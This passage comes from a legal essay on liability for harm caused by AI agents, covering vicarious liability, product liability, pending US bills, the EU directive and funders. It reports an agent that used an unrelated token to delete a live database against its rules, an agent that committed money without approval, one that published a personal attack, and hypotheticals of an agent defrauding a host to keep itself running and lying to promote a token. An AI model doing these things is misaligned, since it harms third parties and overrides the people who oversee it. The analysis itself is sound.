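An employer can be liable for conduct it has expressly forbidden. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus company had told its drivers not to race or obstruct other buses. One driver pulled across the road to block a rival bus and overturned it. The company was liable because the driver was doing his job, though in a way it had prohibited. The American test in the Restatement of Agency is similar. An employee acts outside the scope of employment when the act is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

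*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an agent that acted much like the bus driver. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a credential problem in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. This also deleted the backups, and the whole episode took about nine seconds. PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but the token allowed the deletion and the cloud platform did not require confirmation.

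A human engineer who did this would have been doing assigned work badly, not pursuing a private project. If the deletion had wronged an outsider, it would still have counted as part of the engineer's job, even though it broke safety rules. By the same reasoning, a deployer would be liable for an agent that ignores its instructions while trying to complete its task.

Employers escape liability when a worker acts for purely personal reasons. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an employee published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not liable, because he was pursuing a vendetta against it.

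Lior (2024), in *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines*, thinks AI agents cannot go off on their own in this way, because they have no private lives or interests. Their typical fault is excessive loyalty, which leads them to extreme measures to finish a task. Lior concludes that nothing an AI agent does can fall outside its principal's liability.

This depends on an assumption about how agents behave that may not always hold. Suppose a company gives an agent $10,000 to buy office supplies, and the agent instead defrauds a hosting firm to keep itself running after the company's contract ends. The agent does not seem to be acting in the company's interest. A better reason to hold the company liable is that the hosting firm might otherwise have nobody to sue. When a human employee commits fraud for personal gain, the victim can at least sue the employee, but the hosting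 firm cannot sue the agent.

The case for holding the deployer liable is weaker if someone has hacked the agent. Lior would treat the hacker as the principal. Hackers are hard to find, so Lior would next look to the designer or manufacturer rather than the operator, who can usually do little to prevent hacking.

### Sorting cases by who did the planning

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) would excuse the person who gave the instructions more often than Lior would. Yao looks at who planned the harmful step and compares the arrangement with a familiar relationship between people. The main evidence is the interaction log, which records the instructions, the agent's actions and any approvals.

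| Who planned the step | Human comparison | Who would mainly be liable |
|---|---|---|
| A person directed the AI step by step | None needed; the AI is a tool | Whoever is liable under the ordinary rules, including those on defective products |
| A person set the goal and the agent chose the means | An independent contractor | The developer or deployer that left the agent's powers unrestricted; the person who set the goal, if they controlled or knowingly approved the means |
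| The AI gave advice and a person acted on it | A professional relying on a consultant | The developer, if the product hid its uncertainty; the professional, if they ignored clear warnings |
| The agent pursued a goal nobody gave it | An employee who abandons the job for private purposes | The developer, under strict product liability |

Yao gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He told the organizers he could not pay for it, and ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend.

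Yao treats the sponsorship as a means the agent chose for a goal Heyneman had set. Since he did not control or approve the means, a general request for meetings should not make him responsible for a five-figure commitment. Responsibility would lie mainly with whoever let the agent negotiate without a spending cap or a confirmation step. (Whether the organizers could have held him to the deal is a separate question of contract law.)

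It can be hard to tell whether an agent was choosing a means to its assigned goal or pursuing a new goal. To decide, a court would ask whether a person set an overall goal, whether a chain of steps connects that goal to the harmful step, and whether the agent's permissions covered the harmful step. It would also ask whether the agent took a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one or one that affected outsiders, without confirmation.

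Yao discusses a February 2026 incident in which a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, respond to activity on the site and write a blog. Yao thinks the agent was drifting toward a goal of its own when it wrote the attack, but the attack could also have been a way to get the code accepted.

A more serious weakness of the comparison with a contractor is that an AI agent is not a separate business that victims can sue. People who hire contractors can reasonably avoid vicarious liability because the contractor is one. Yao relies on the developer's liability instead, but that may be of little use if the developer supplied a free model and has no connection to the victim. The comparison also favors deployers who specify less, since someone who says only "grow the wallet" has controlled none of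 the means.

### The developer as a second employer

Deployers do not have sole control over what an agent does. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer that configures a shopping agent to favor stores it shares revenue with. The shopper cannot see these instructions and believes the agent is looking for the best deal.

According to The Regulatory Review, the law professor Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals". They have a lasting but hidden influence over agents but fit no existing category of agency law, so courts have no clear basis for imposing certain duties on them. Lee would adapt agency law's existing duties, such as an agent's duty of loyalty, to account for developers.

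The law could go further and make the developer vicariously liable alongside the deployer. Courts have already had to decide which of two employers is liable for a worker's carelessness. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1947), a port authority hired out a crane and its driver to a cargo-handling firm, and the driver carelessly injured someone. The contract made the driver the firm's employee. The House of Lords nevertheless held the port authority liable because it still controlled how he worked the crane, even though the firm told him what to lift.

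A deployer also tells its agent what to achieve, while the developer's training shapes how the agent does it. Read strictly, *Mersey Docks* would therefore make the developer liable instead of the deployer. But in *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), the English Court of Appeal accepted that two employers can be vicariously liable for the same worker. Lior reaches a similar result for AI, with every principal liable for the full loss. In Lior's example, a shopping mall is liable for a security robot that runs over an infant, and the designer shares the liability if it knew of the malfunction and failed to fix it.

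A developer looks most like a second employer when it takes a share of what the agent earns, as with the shopping agent. A developer that charges a flat fee and cannot see the agent's work has much less of the control and benefit that justify an employer's liability.

### Duties that cannot be handed to someone else

Some duties remain with a party even if it has someone else perform them. The Taskforce's final statement discusses these non-delegable duties as a separate basis for liability. A hospital that uses a diagnostic tool, for example, cannot avoid liability to a patient by blaming the tool's developer for a defect. The tool does not need to be a legal person, because the hospital is liable for breaking its own duty.

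According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce thinks a party with such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not careless in allowing the use of AI. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin add that the hospital could claim a contribution from the developer.

These duties are rare. The leading English case, *Woodland v Essex* (2013), concerned a schoolgirl who suffered a severe brain injury during a swimming lesson that the school had outsourced. Such a duty generally arises only when an existing relationship places a vulnerable or dependent person in the defendant's care. Usually, the outside contractor must also have been negligent. Software cannot be negligent, so if an AI tool fails even though its developer took every reasonable precaution, it is uncertain whether a court would hold the hospital liable.

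This route does little for most people who lose money through an agent. Strangers who read a social media post are not in the deployer's care. A client who hands savings to an adviser has a better argument, though *Woodland* concerned a child's physical safety. Ayres and Balkin would instead protect the client by requiring a company that uses AI for a fiduciary's work, such as managing a client's money, to meet the highest standard of care.

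### When the agent's words are the deployer's own

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong advice about bereavement discounts, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the customer had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another.

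In *Moffatt*, the tribunal treated the chatbot's statement as the airline's own, so it did not need vicarious liability. Whittaker reports the Taskforce's similar view that a company will generally be liable for negligent misrepresentation if it held out a chatbot as communicating on its behalf. Both positions depend on a relationship between the company and the person who relied on the statement. *Moffatt* was also a small consumer claim, and the decision binds no other court.

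Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), also refuses to treat agents as independent actors. According to Brinsa, Ferguson promised at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when AI companies blamed a system for escaping human control, the audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. The PocketOS agent is a counterexample because it broke its written rules, although it used only the access it had.

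Ferguson was describing how he wants to enforce existing law, not announcing a new rule. He also does not hold every AI company liable for misuse. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he thought a provider should be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a customer would use the tool illegally. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, while experts doubt that US law covers rogue agents.

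Treating an AI agent as a tool stops a deployer from blaming it, but can also leave victims worse off than if a human had wronged them. A company whose employee lies to customers is vicariously liable for the employee's deceit. If a tool gives customers the same false information, they have to prove that someone at the company was dishonest. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices without proving an intent to deceive, but private individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act.

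### The token case under an employer's rule

Suppose a human promoter working for the deployer had bought the token, invented the exchange listing and sold at the peak. The buyers could sue the deployer for the promoter's deceit. The deployer's own honesty and care would be no defence, and the bar on recovering pure economic loss does not apply to deceit. If a statute treated an AI agent's conduct like an employee's, the buyers' claim would depend on whether the agent's announcement counts as a lie.

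The deployer's relationship with the agent and the announcement's connection with the agent's job are both easy to establish. The deployer set the agent's goal, could stop it and stood to gain from its trades. The announcement was a means of growing the wallet, which was the agent's task. An instruction never to publish false statements would not have protected the deployer, just as the ban on obstructing other buses did not protect the company in *Limpus*.

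The agent's state of mind is harder to prove. A court could presume that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its announcement, but that would show only that it meant people to buy, not that it knew the announcement was false. A human promoter who honestly believed in the listing would not have committed deceit. A court could instead ask whether a person with the information in the agent's records could have believed the announcement. If the agent had received no report of a listing, such a person would at best have been indifferent to the truth, which is enough for deceit. The claim would fail if the agent had relied on a convincing fake press release.

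An objective standard for the deployer could lead to a different result. Where the law requires a human to have acted knowingly or recklessly, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people who designed and used the AI acted reasonably. A deployer that could have required approval for posts but chose not to would probably be liable. A deployer that had taken every reasonable precaution would not be liable, although an employer in the same position would be. Ayres and Balkin do not discuss whether the bar on recovering purely financial losses would apply to this modified form of deceit. If it did, the buyers would face the same obstacle as in negligence.

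Under Yao's approach, the false announcement would probably count as a means the agent chose to achieve the deployer's goal. A deployer that built the agent itself, with no check on public posts, could be liable for that design. If the deployer had instead bought the agent from a system provider that offered no approval step, more of the liability would fall on the provider.

If the deployer were liable for the agent's lie as an employer is for an employee's, the buyers would have their best claim so far. The claim would not depend on whether the developer had disclosed its test results, and the rule would not affect honest trades. But the buyers could still collect no more than $400,000. The model developer would have to contribute under this rule only if a court or legislature treated it as a second employer.

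## The developer should answer like a manufacturer

If deployers were liable as keepers or employers are, thousands of them could each have to pay for harm caused by the same flaw in an AI model, such as a tendency to lie for money, even though only the model's developer can remove the flaw. Product liability would instead treat the developer as the manufacturer of a defective product.

Justice Roger Traynor gave the classic argument for holding manufacturers liable without fault in *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand. The California Supreme Court held the bottler liable for negligence. Traynor agreed with the result but thought the bottler should pay even if it had been careful. He reasoned that a manufacturer can guard against hazards that the public cannot anticipate, and can insure against the cost and recover it through its prices.

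A model developer is in a similar position. It chooses the training data and methods, and it sees the test results. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can correct every agent that uses the model with a single new version.

Suppose 10,000 deployers each run one trading agent on the same model, and each agent has a 0.1% chance per year of making a false announcement that costs strangers $2,000,000. The expected loss is $2,000 per agent each year, or $20 million in total. If a human reviewer costs $10,000 a year, no single deployer has a financial reason to hire one. But if the developer could remove nine tenths of the risk with $5 million of retraining, it would prevent $18 million in expected losses in the first year. It could cover the remaining $2 million by charging each deployer $200 more.

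The idea has support in both US parties. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes the Republican senator Josh Hawley on agents: "At the end of the day, they're a product." The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model law for US states, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026). It states that developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to smaller companies, which have little ability to test the model or make it safe.

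### What counts as a defect

US law recognizes three kinds of defect, which the Restatement of Torts defines as follows:

- A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design. The manufacturer is liable even if it took all possible care.
- It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving that design out made the product not reasonably safe.
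- It has a warning defect if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe.

Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects. Claims over design or warnings depend on what would have been reasonable, so they resemble negligence claims. Some states, including California, also let a claimant prove a design defect by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

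These tests are awkward to apply to a model that lies in, say, one run in a thousand. A bottler can compare the bottle that exploded with others in the batch, but the copy of a model that lied is identical to the copies that told the truth. The difference comes from the inputs and from randomness in how the text is generated.

A claimant could instead compare the lie with the developer's own design for the model. Some developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and these usually call for honesty. A model that lies departs from that design, much as a cracked bottle departs from the bottler's. But this test would make a developer strictly liable for every departure from its published aims, and a developer could reduce its liability by publishing less ambitious ones.

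A design claim is more promising. An expert might show that a different training method cuts the rate of lying from one run in 1,000 to one in 10,000 at little extra cost. If that method also made the model much worse at useful work, the court would have to weigh the two effects. The developer might argue that human promoters lie more often than its model does. But a model that completes a million such tasks a day would lie in 1,000 of them, and the developer could prevent 900 of those lies by using the other method.

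The Future of Life Institute's bill would add human control to the design test. A court would consider whether a person could have understood the model's operation and stopped it in time to prevent the harm. A developer would not avoid liability just by including a stop button that nobody could realistically use.

Under product liability, a developer can be liable for failing to warn of dangers it knew about or should have known about. If it kept its test results secret, victims could be left with no claim under the keeper's rules that require knowledge, but they would have a product liability claim against the developer. Warning deployers would not fully protect the developer either, because in US law a warning generally does not excuse a design that the manufacturer could reasonably have made safer.

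### Flawed training data as a manufacturing defect

Herbosch accepts that the distinction between design and manufacturing does not fit AI neatly, and proposes classifying inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. A claimant would then not have to show that a reasonable developer would have designed the model differently. Training data would be like a raw material such as flour. A baker who unknowingly uses contaminated flour sells a defective loaf, even if the recipe is sound.

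The comparison works best when the data contains an identifiable error. If a developer trained a model on exchange announcements that a supplier had mislabeled, the model would differ from the one the developer meant to build. But a general-purpose model learns from a vast amount of text, much of it false, and a court would need a standard for when the data was inadequate. If the standard were what a reasonable developer would have collected, the claim would again be close to negligence.

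Data is also only one source of a model's behavior, since developers train models partly by rewarding successful results. A model rewarded for profits in a simulated market might learn to make false announcements because they increase profits, even if all its data was accurate. Herbosch's classification would not cover that flaw unless the law treated the reward as part of the data.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill before the US Senate, instead counts training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning as part of a product's "design", according to the text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee. The same bad dataset could therefore lead to strict liability under Herbosch's proposal, but under the bill to a dispute over whether the design was reasonable.

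### The EU's new directive

The European Union has gone furthest in treating software as a product. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 product liability directive and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Each member state must write it into national law by that date. Until a state does, the directive normally creates no obligations between private parties, so victims in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the older law for a time.

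The new directive lists software as a product, and its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the beginning, mention AI systems. Software counts whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect on the product of any ability to keep learning after release. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for harm from that behavior.

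The manufacturer can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale, if they come from software updates or other changes within its control. It has a defense if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may limit it. A developer would struggle to use this defense for a model that lies, because researchers have documented that behavior many times.

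Several parties can be liable for the same defect:

- the manufacturer of the finished product, which for an agent is usually the system provider;
- the manufacturer of a defective component, which could be the model developer;
- the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU;
- anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market.

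A business that builds an agent for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so some deployers would be liable. The victim can claim the whole loss from any liable party, and contract terms cannot remove that right. The directive also makes it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove a defect.

But only individuals, not companies, can claim under these rules, and only for certain kinds of damage. Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes, and damage to property other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes. Under Recital 24, other kinds of damage, "such as pure economic loss", should not by themselves trigger liability under the directive.

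A person can recover financial losses that result from covered damage. If an agent deletes the only copy of the key to someone's private crypto wallet holding €20,000, it has destroyed data, so the owner could probably claim the €20,000 as a resulting loss. If the agent instead spends the €20,000 on a worthless token, it has destroyed no data and damaged no property, so the owner has no claim under the directive. A company like PocketOS could not use the directive to recover the cost of its deleted database.

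The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made fault and causation easier to prove in negligence-type claims over AI, while leaving national law to decide which kinds of damage were recoverable. It might have helped people in France who lost only money, because French law does not generally bar claims for purely financial loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. French victims can still sue under ordinary French law, but without the directive's help in proving their case.

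### Whether software and its statements are products

In the UK, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the 1985 directive. It applies to goods and electricity, and most lawyers think that software supplied on its own, such as an AI model used over the internet, is neither. A faulty program can make a physical device defective, so someone whose robot catches fire because of its software may have a claim. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing whether the Act suits digital products and AI. But reclassifying software would not help people who lose only money, because the Act compensates only for death, injury and damage to private property.

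American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a man released before trial allegedly killed a woman's son, and she sued over the algorithm that helped judges decide whom to release. A federal appeals court held that the algorithm was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it provided information and recommendations.

The mother in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) got further. She claimed that the company's chatbot had contributed to her teenage son's suicide. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites the case as a sign that courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products, because the judge allowed her product liability claim to proceed. But the judge limited the claim to defects in the app itself, not the ideas and expressions it contained.

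That distinction matters for an agent that harms people through false statements. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a US appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. The EU's highest court ruled similarly in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

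A developer could argue that its agent's false announcement is also just information. The better reply is that the model's design produced the announcement, whereas an author wrote the encyclopedia. A claim that the developer should have trained the model differently or required approval for public posts is about how the product works, much like the surviving claim in *Garcia*. The Future of Life Institute's bill would settle the question by treating harmful outputs as the product of the model.

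Even if AI models are products, the US economic loss rule still limits product liability claims for purely financial losses. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), defective turbines on four oil tankers damaged only themselves. The companies chartering the ships sued for repair costs and lost income. The Supreme Court rejected their product liability claim and left such losses to contract law. *East River* was a maritime case, but most states apply a similar rule. *Garcia* involved a death, so it did not test whether someone who loses only money can sue an AI company as a manufacturer.

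### The bills in Congress

The bills now before Congress differ most in which harms they cover and whether a careful developer would still have to pay. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents define who pays for damage by rogue agents or how much care companies must take in developing them.

#### The AI LEAD Act

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would do the most for people who lose only money, because its definition of harm lists "financial or reputational injury" separately from property damage. A court could hardly apply the usual economic loss rule without ignoring those words.

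Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, says victims could sue a developer over a defective design, a missing warning, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* adds that a claimant could point to a reasonable alternative design or argue that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", a term the bill does not define. A court could also infer a design defect without proof of the specific flaw if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from such a defect. This would help claimants when nobody can explain why a model lied.

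The bill is much easier on deployers. A deployer would be liable like a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss the claim against it, as long as the developer was solvent and a party to the case. If the developer was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would have to pay in its place and could try to recover the money later. This protects victims, but a careless deployer with a solvent developer would face little risk of liability.

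The bill has made little visible progress. wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* tracking page lists no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. It will expire if it does not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, though its sponsors can introduce it again.

#### The bill on agents that hack

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have introduced a narrower bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, as Graham (2026) reported on October 1 in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, which is hard to apply to agents because it requires proof of intent.

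*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a US senator's bill under which an operator would face civil and criminal liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew or should have known that its agent could hack.

This bill would help the cloud provider that Alice's assistant hacked, at least if the developer's safeguards were inadequate. It would not help the provider if every company had taken reasonable care, which was the hardest version of that case for negligence law. It also would not help people who lose money to an agent that lies without hacking anything.

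#### The CLAIM Act

In October, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released draft legislation that would set a stricter rule. Her CLAIM Act would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the bill is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Token buyers are among the third parties who need this. At a Senate hearing a few days before the release, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, Roll Call reports.

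#### The Senate talks on a duty of care

Senate Majority Leader John Thune has been negotiating a separate bill with senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would give developers of the most advanced models a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in court. The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September.

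A duty limited to catastrophes would not help someone who lost their savings on a token. The bill would also override state AI laws. If it displaced state liability rules without replacing them, victims of ordinary financial harm would lose legal claims.

Other drafts would override less state law. Hujber reports that the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, would displace state laws on the development of AI models but keep common law remedies such as negligence claims. The Trump America AI Act, another discussion draft, would override certain state AI rules but let states provide stronger protections, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). According to Mondaq's article of the same title, the Act would expose developers to negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, including for financial harm.

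### Objections to making developers pay

Developers of general-purpose models say they cannot foresee everything customers will do with them. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's comparison with a knife manufacturer supports them when a customer misuses a model. But a knife manufacturer may well be liable if the blade comes loose while someone is slicing bread, and an agent that lies in response to an ordinary instruction is more like a defective knife than a misused one.

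A stronger objection is that deployers also shape an agent's behavior, through their instructions, tools and further training. A developer liable for every result would pay for choices it never saw. The AI LEAD Act and the Future of Life Institute's bill both make an exception for substantial changes, but the institute's exception would not cover routine fine-tuning, prompting, or changes that the developer should have known its release would enable. The developer would have to prove that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm.

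Ayrey made Truth Terminal by training Llama further, which changed the model's character a great deal. But Meta released Llama so that people could customize it, so under the institute's bill Meta might remain liable as the bot's manufacturer, even though it had no part in the further training. The bill softens this by letting a developer claim contributions from others according to their share in causing the harm, but the developer would recover little if the other party were an artist with few assets.

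Traynor's argument is also weaker for models that anyone can download. The developer cannot correct copies people have already downloaded, and it cannot raise the price of a model it gives away. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a commercial product, the victim can sue that company for the software's defects instead. But when someone downloads a free model and runs an agent at home, that person may be the only one the victim can sue.

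If the developer spreads the cost of liability by charging every customer the same price, a business that uses an agent to schedule meetings subsidizes one that uses an agent to promote tokens. The developer could charge more for risky uses or refuse them, but it would have to know what its customers are doing. Deployers would also take less care if the developer paid for all the harm their mistakes caused.

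The final objection is that liability would discourage useful innovation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warns that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. At the September 30 hearing where Ohm testified, Republican senators stressed the need to keep up with China, according to Roll Call.

Liability for real losses does not by itself make a worthwhile product unprofitable. If a model earns its developer $10 million and causes $2 million in losses, the developer can pay for them and still profit. According to Herbosch, the objection has more force when much of a system's benefit goes to people other than the company behind it. If the model earns the developer only $1 million but brings other people $9 million in benefits, full liability for the same $2 million would drive it off the market, even though society gains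 from it. This is a reason to limit developers' liability for some widely useful systems, perhaps free research models. It hardly applies to an agent that mainly earns trading profits for its deployer.

### The token case under a manufacturer's rule

The buyers still own their tokens, which are undamaged but worth less. Most existing and proposed product rules don't cover a loss of value alone, so the claim fails before anyone considers whether the model was defective.

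| Rule | Status | Does it cover the buyers' loss? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2024/2853 | Applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | No, it excludes pure economic loss |
| UK Consumer Protection Act | In force | No, and software on its own is probably not a product |
| Product liability in most US states | In force | Generally no, because of the economic loss rule |
| AI LEAD Act | Referred to a Senate committee | Yes, it covers financial injury |
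| AI Agent Accountability Act | Introduced in the Senate | No, because the agent did not hack anything |
| CLAIM Act | Draft | Depends on the losses that the final text covers |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's bill | Under negotiation | Probably not, since its duty concerns catastrophic risks |

If the AI LEAD Act were law, the buyers would have a realistic claim against the model developer. Their case would be strongest if the developer's tests had shown that the model makes false statements to make money. If the developer released the model without warning deployers, the buyers could sue for failure to warn. If it did warn them, the buyers could still argue that a reasonable change in training would have prevented the lie. If the tests had revealed nothing, the buyers would have to show that better tests would have revealed the problem, or persuade the court to infer a defect from the announcement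 itself.

The system provider, if there was one, might be easier to hold liable. Requiring approval for public posts is a simple alternative design, and a missing approval step is much easier to prove than a flaw in a model's training. The provider could argue that customers wanted an agent that worked without supervision, but the people who lost money were not its customers.

The deployer's liability under the bill would depend on who built the agent. Someone who designs a system for their own commercial use counts as a developer, so a deployer that built the agent itself could be liable for leaving out the approval step. If it bought the agent and left the approval feature switched off, the court would dismiss the claim against it, provided the developer was solvent and in court. The deployer would then pay nothing under the bill, even though it was the party that could most easily have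 stopped the announcement.

If the buyers won a claim against the developer, they could recover their full $2,000,000 instead of the $400,000 they could collect from the deployer and the agent's wallet. If the deployer had built the agent and a court set the deployer's share at half, the developer could claim $1,000,000 from the deployer in contribution. The developer would recover at most $400,000 of that, so it would bear at least $1,600,000 itself. The funder would owe nothing because it made no product.

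## The funder should answer too

The agent in the token case needed the funder's $300,000 to buy the tokens it later promoted. Yet none of the rules discussed so far makes the funder pay, because the funder did not run, employ or make the agent. People who want funders to share the loss argue that the funder chose to give an unsupervised program control of that much money. Whether existing law makes a funder liable depends mainly on what the funder received for its money.

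### What a funder gets for its money

| Form of funding | Control | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Gift without conditions | None once the money has gone | None |
| Loan | Whatever the loan contract allows, such as reports, spending limits or early repayment | Repayment with interest |
| Shares in the deployer's company | Votes on the company's directors, and sometimes a seat on the board | Dividends and any rise in the value of the shares |
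| Tokens with votes | Votes on proposals, in proportion to the tokens held | Any rise in the token's price, and sometimes a share of revenue |
| Share of the agent's profits | None, unless the contract adds it | A percentage of what the agent earns |

The bitcoin that Andreessen sent to Truth Terminal was a gift. Many arrangements combine several forms of funding. For instance, a lender may take part of its interest as a share of profits.

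The law normally shields all these funders. People generally have no duty to stop someone else from causing harm, so a donor or lender is not careless just because the recipient was. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they paid for their shares but do not owe the company's debts. Someone who paid $1,000 for shares loses at most $1,000, even if the company owes its victims $2,000,000. Limited liability lets people invest in businesses they have no time to watch.

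Shareholders get limited liability because someone registered a company. People who hold an agent's tokens, or share its profits under a private agreement, may have no company to shield them from claims by the agent's victims.

### When a funder becomes a partner

Under US law, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, even if they never intended to be. Each partner is liable for all the partnership's debts.

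Most states presume that someone who receives a share of a business's profits is a partner, unless the share is paid as interest on a loan. In *Martin v. Peyton* (1927), three men lent a failing New York brokerage securities worth $2.5 million in return for 40% of its profits, up to a limit. They could inspect its books and veto deals they thought too speculative, but they could not start a deal or bind the firm. New York's highest court held that they were lenders, not partners.

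A lender that takes over more of the borrower's business can lose its protection from liability. Cargill, a large grain company, financed a small grain dealer in Minnesota that collapsed owing farmers about $2 million. In *Jenson Farms v. Cargill* (1981), the state's supreme court held Cargill liable to the farmers. Cargill had interfered so much in the dealer's affairs that the dealer had become its legal agent, and a principal owes what its agent promises on its behalf.

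### *Samuels v. Lido DAO*

The leading recent case on funders concerns Lido DAO, a decentralized autonomous organization, which is a group that runs partly on software and makes decisions by a vote of its token holders. Lido DAO is not an AI agent, but its defenders argued that it was software without human managers, and an agent's backers might argue the same.

Lido offers staking, in which people earn rewards for putting up cryptocurrency as a guarantee that they will process a network's transactions honestly. Staking on the Ethereum network takes at least 32 Ether, worth over $99,000 in November 2024, so Lido pools smaller amounts and keeps 5% of the rewards. Its three founders created one billion LDO tokens, which carry votes. Paradigm, a crypto investment firm, bought 100 million of them in 2021. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz later spent $70 million on LDO, and another,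 Dragonfly, spent $25 million. Robot Ventures was one of several buyers in a sale of 30 million tokens.

Andrew Samuels bought about 132 LDO tokens on a crypto exchange in the spring of 2023 and sold them at a loss in June. He sued that December, claiming that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The founders were abroad or could not be found, so he also sued the four investment firms as Lido's partners.

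Lido did not respond at first. With the judge's permission, the plaintiff served the lawsuit by posting it on Lido's online forum under the title *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint*. Lido DAO's tokenholders voted to appoint an entity to answer the claim. A company called Dolphin CL then appeared in court and argued that nobody could sue Lido because it was just software.

In *Andrew Samuels v. Lido DAO, et al*, the federal judge Vince Chhabria (2024) rejected that argument on November 18, 2024. By Samuels's account, Lido made decisions by vote, kept a treasury and had hired more than 70 people, so its actions were those of "an entity run by people". Its founders had agreed to run a business for profit, which was enough to form a partnership under California law. They did not need an explicit agreement to share profits, because profit sharing is only evidence of a partnership.

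Chhabria then looked at whether each firm had taken a meaningful part in running Lido:

- **Paradigm** stayed in the case. Samuels alleged that it had guided Lido's development, and Lido's website had advertised the expertise it could lend to governance.
- **Andreessen Horowitz** stayed in. It had announced that it would take part in governance, and at least once it gave its view on what Lido should focus on.
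- **Dragonfly** stayed in, though Chhabria called it a closer call. It had used its votes to help approve a sale of more tokens to itself, and said it looked forward to being more active.
- **Robot Ventures** got out. Samuels alleged that Lido had chosen it for its expertise and that one of its founders had praised Lido, but not that it had done anything in governance.

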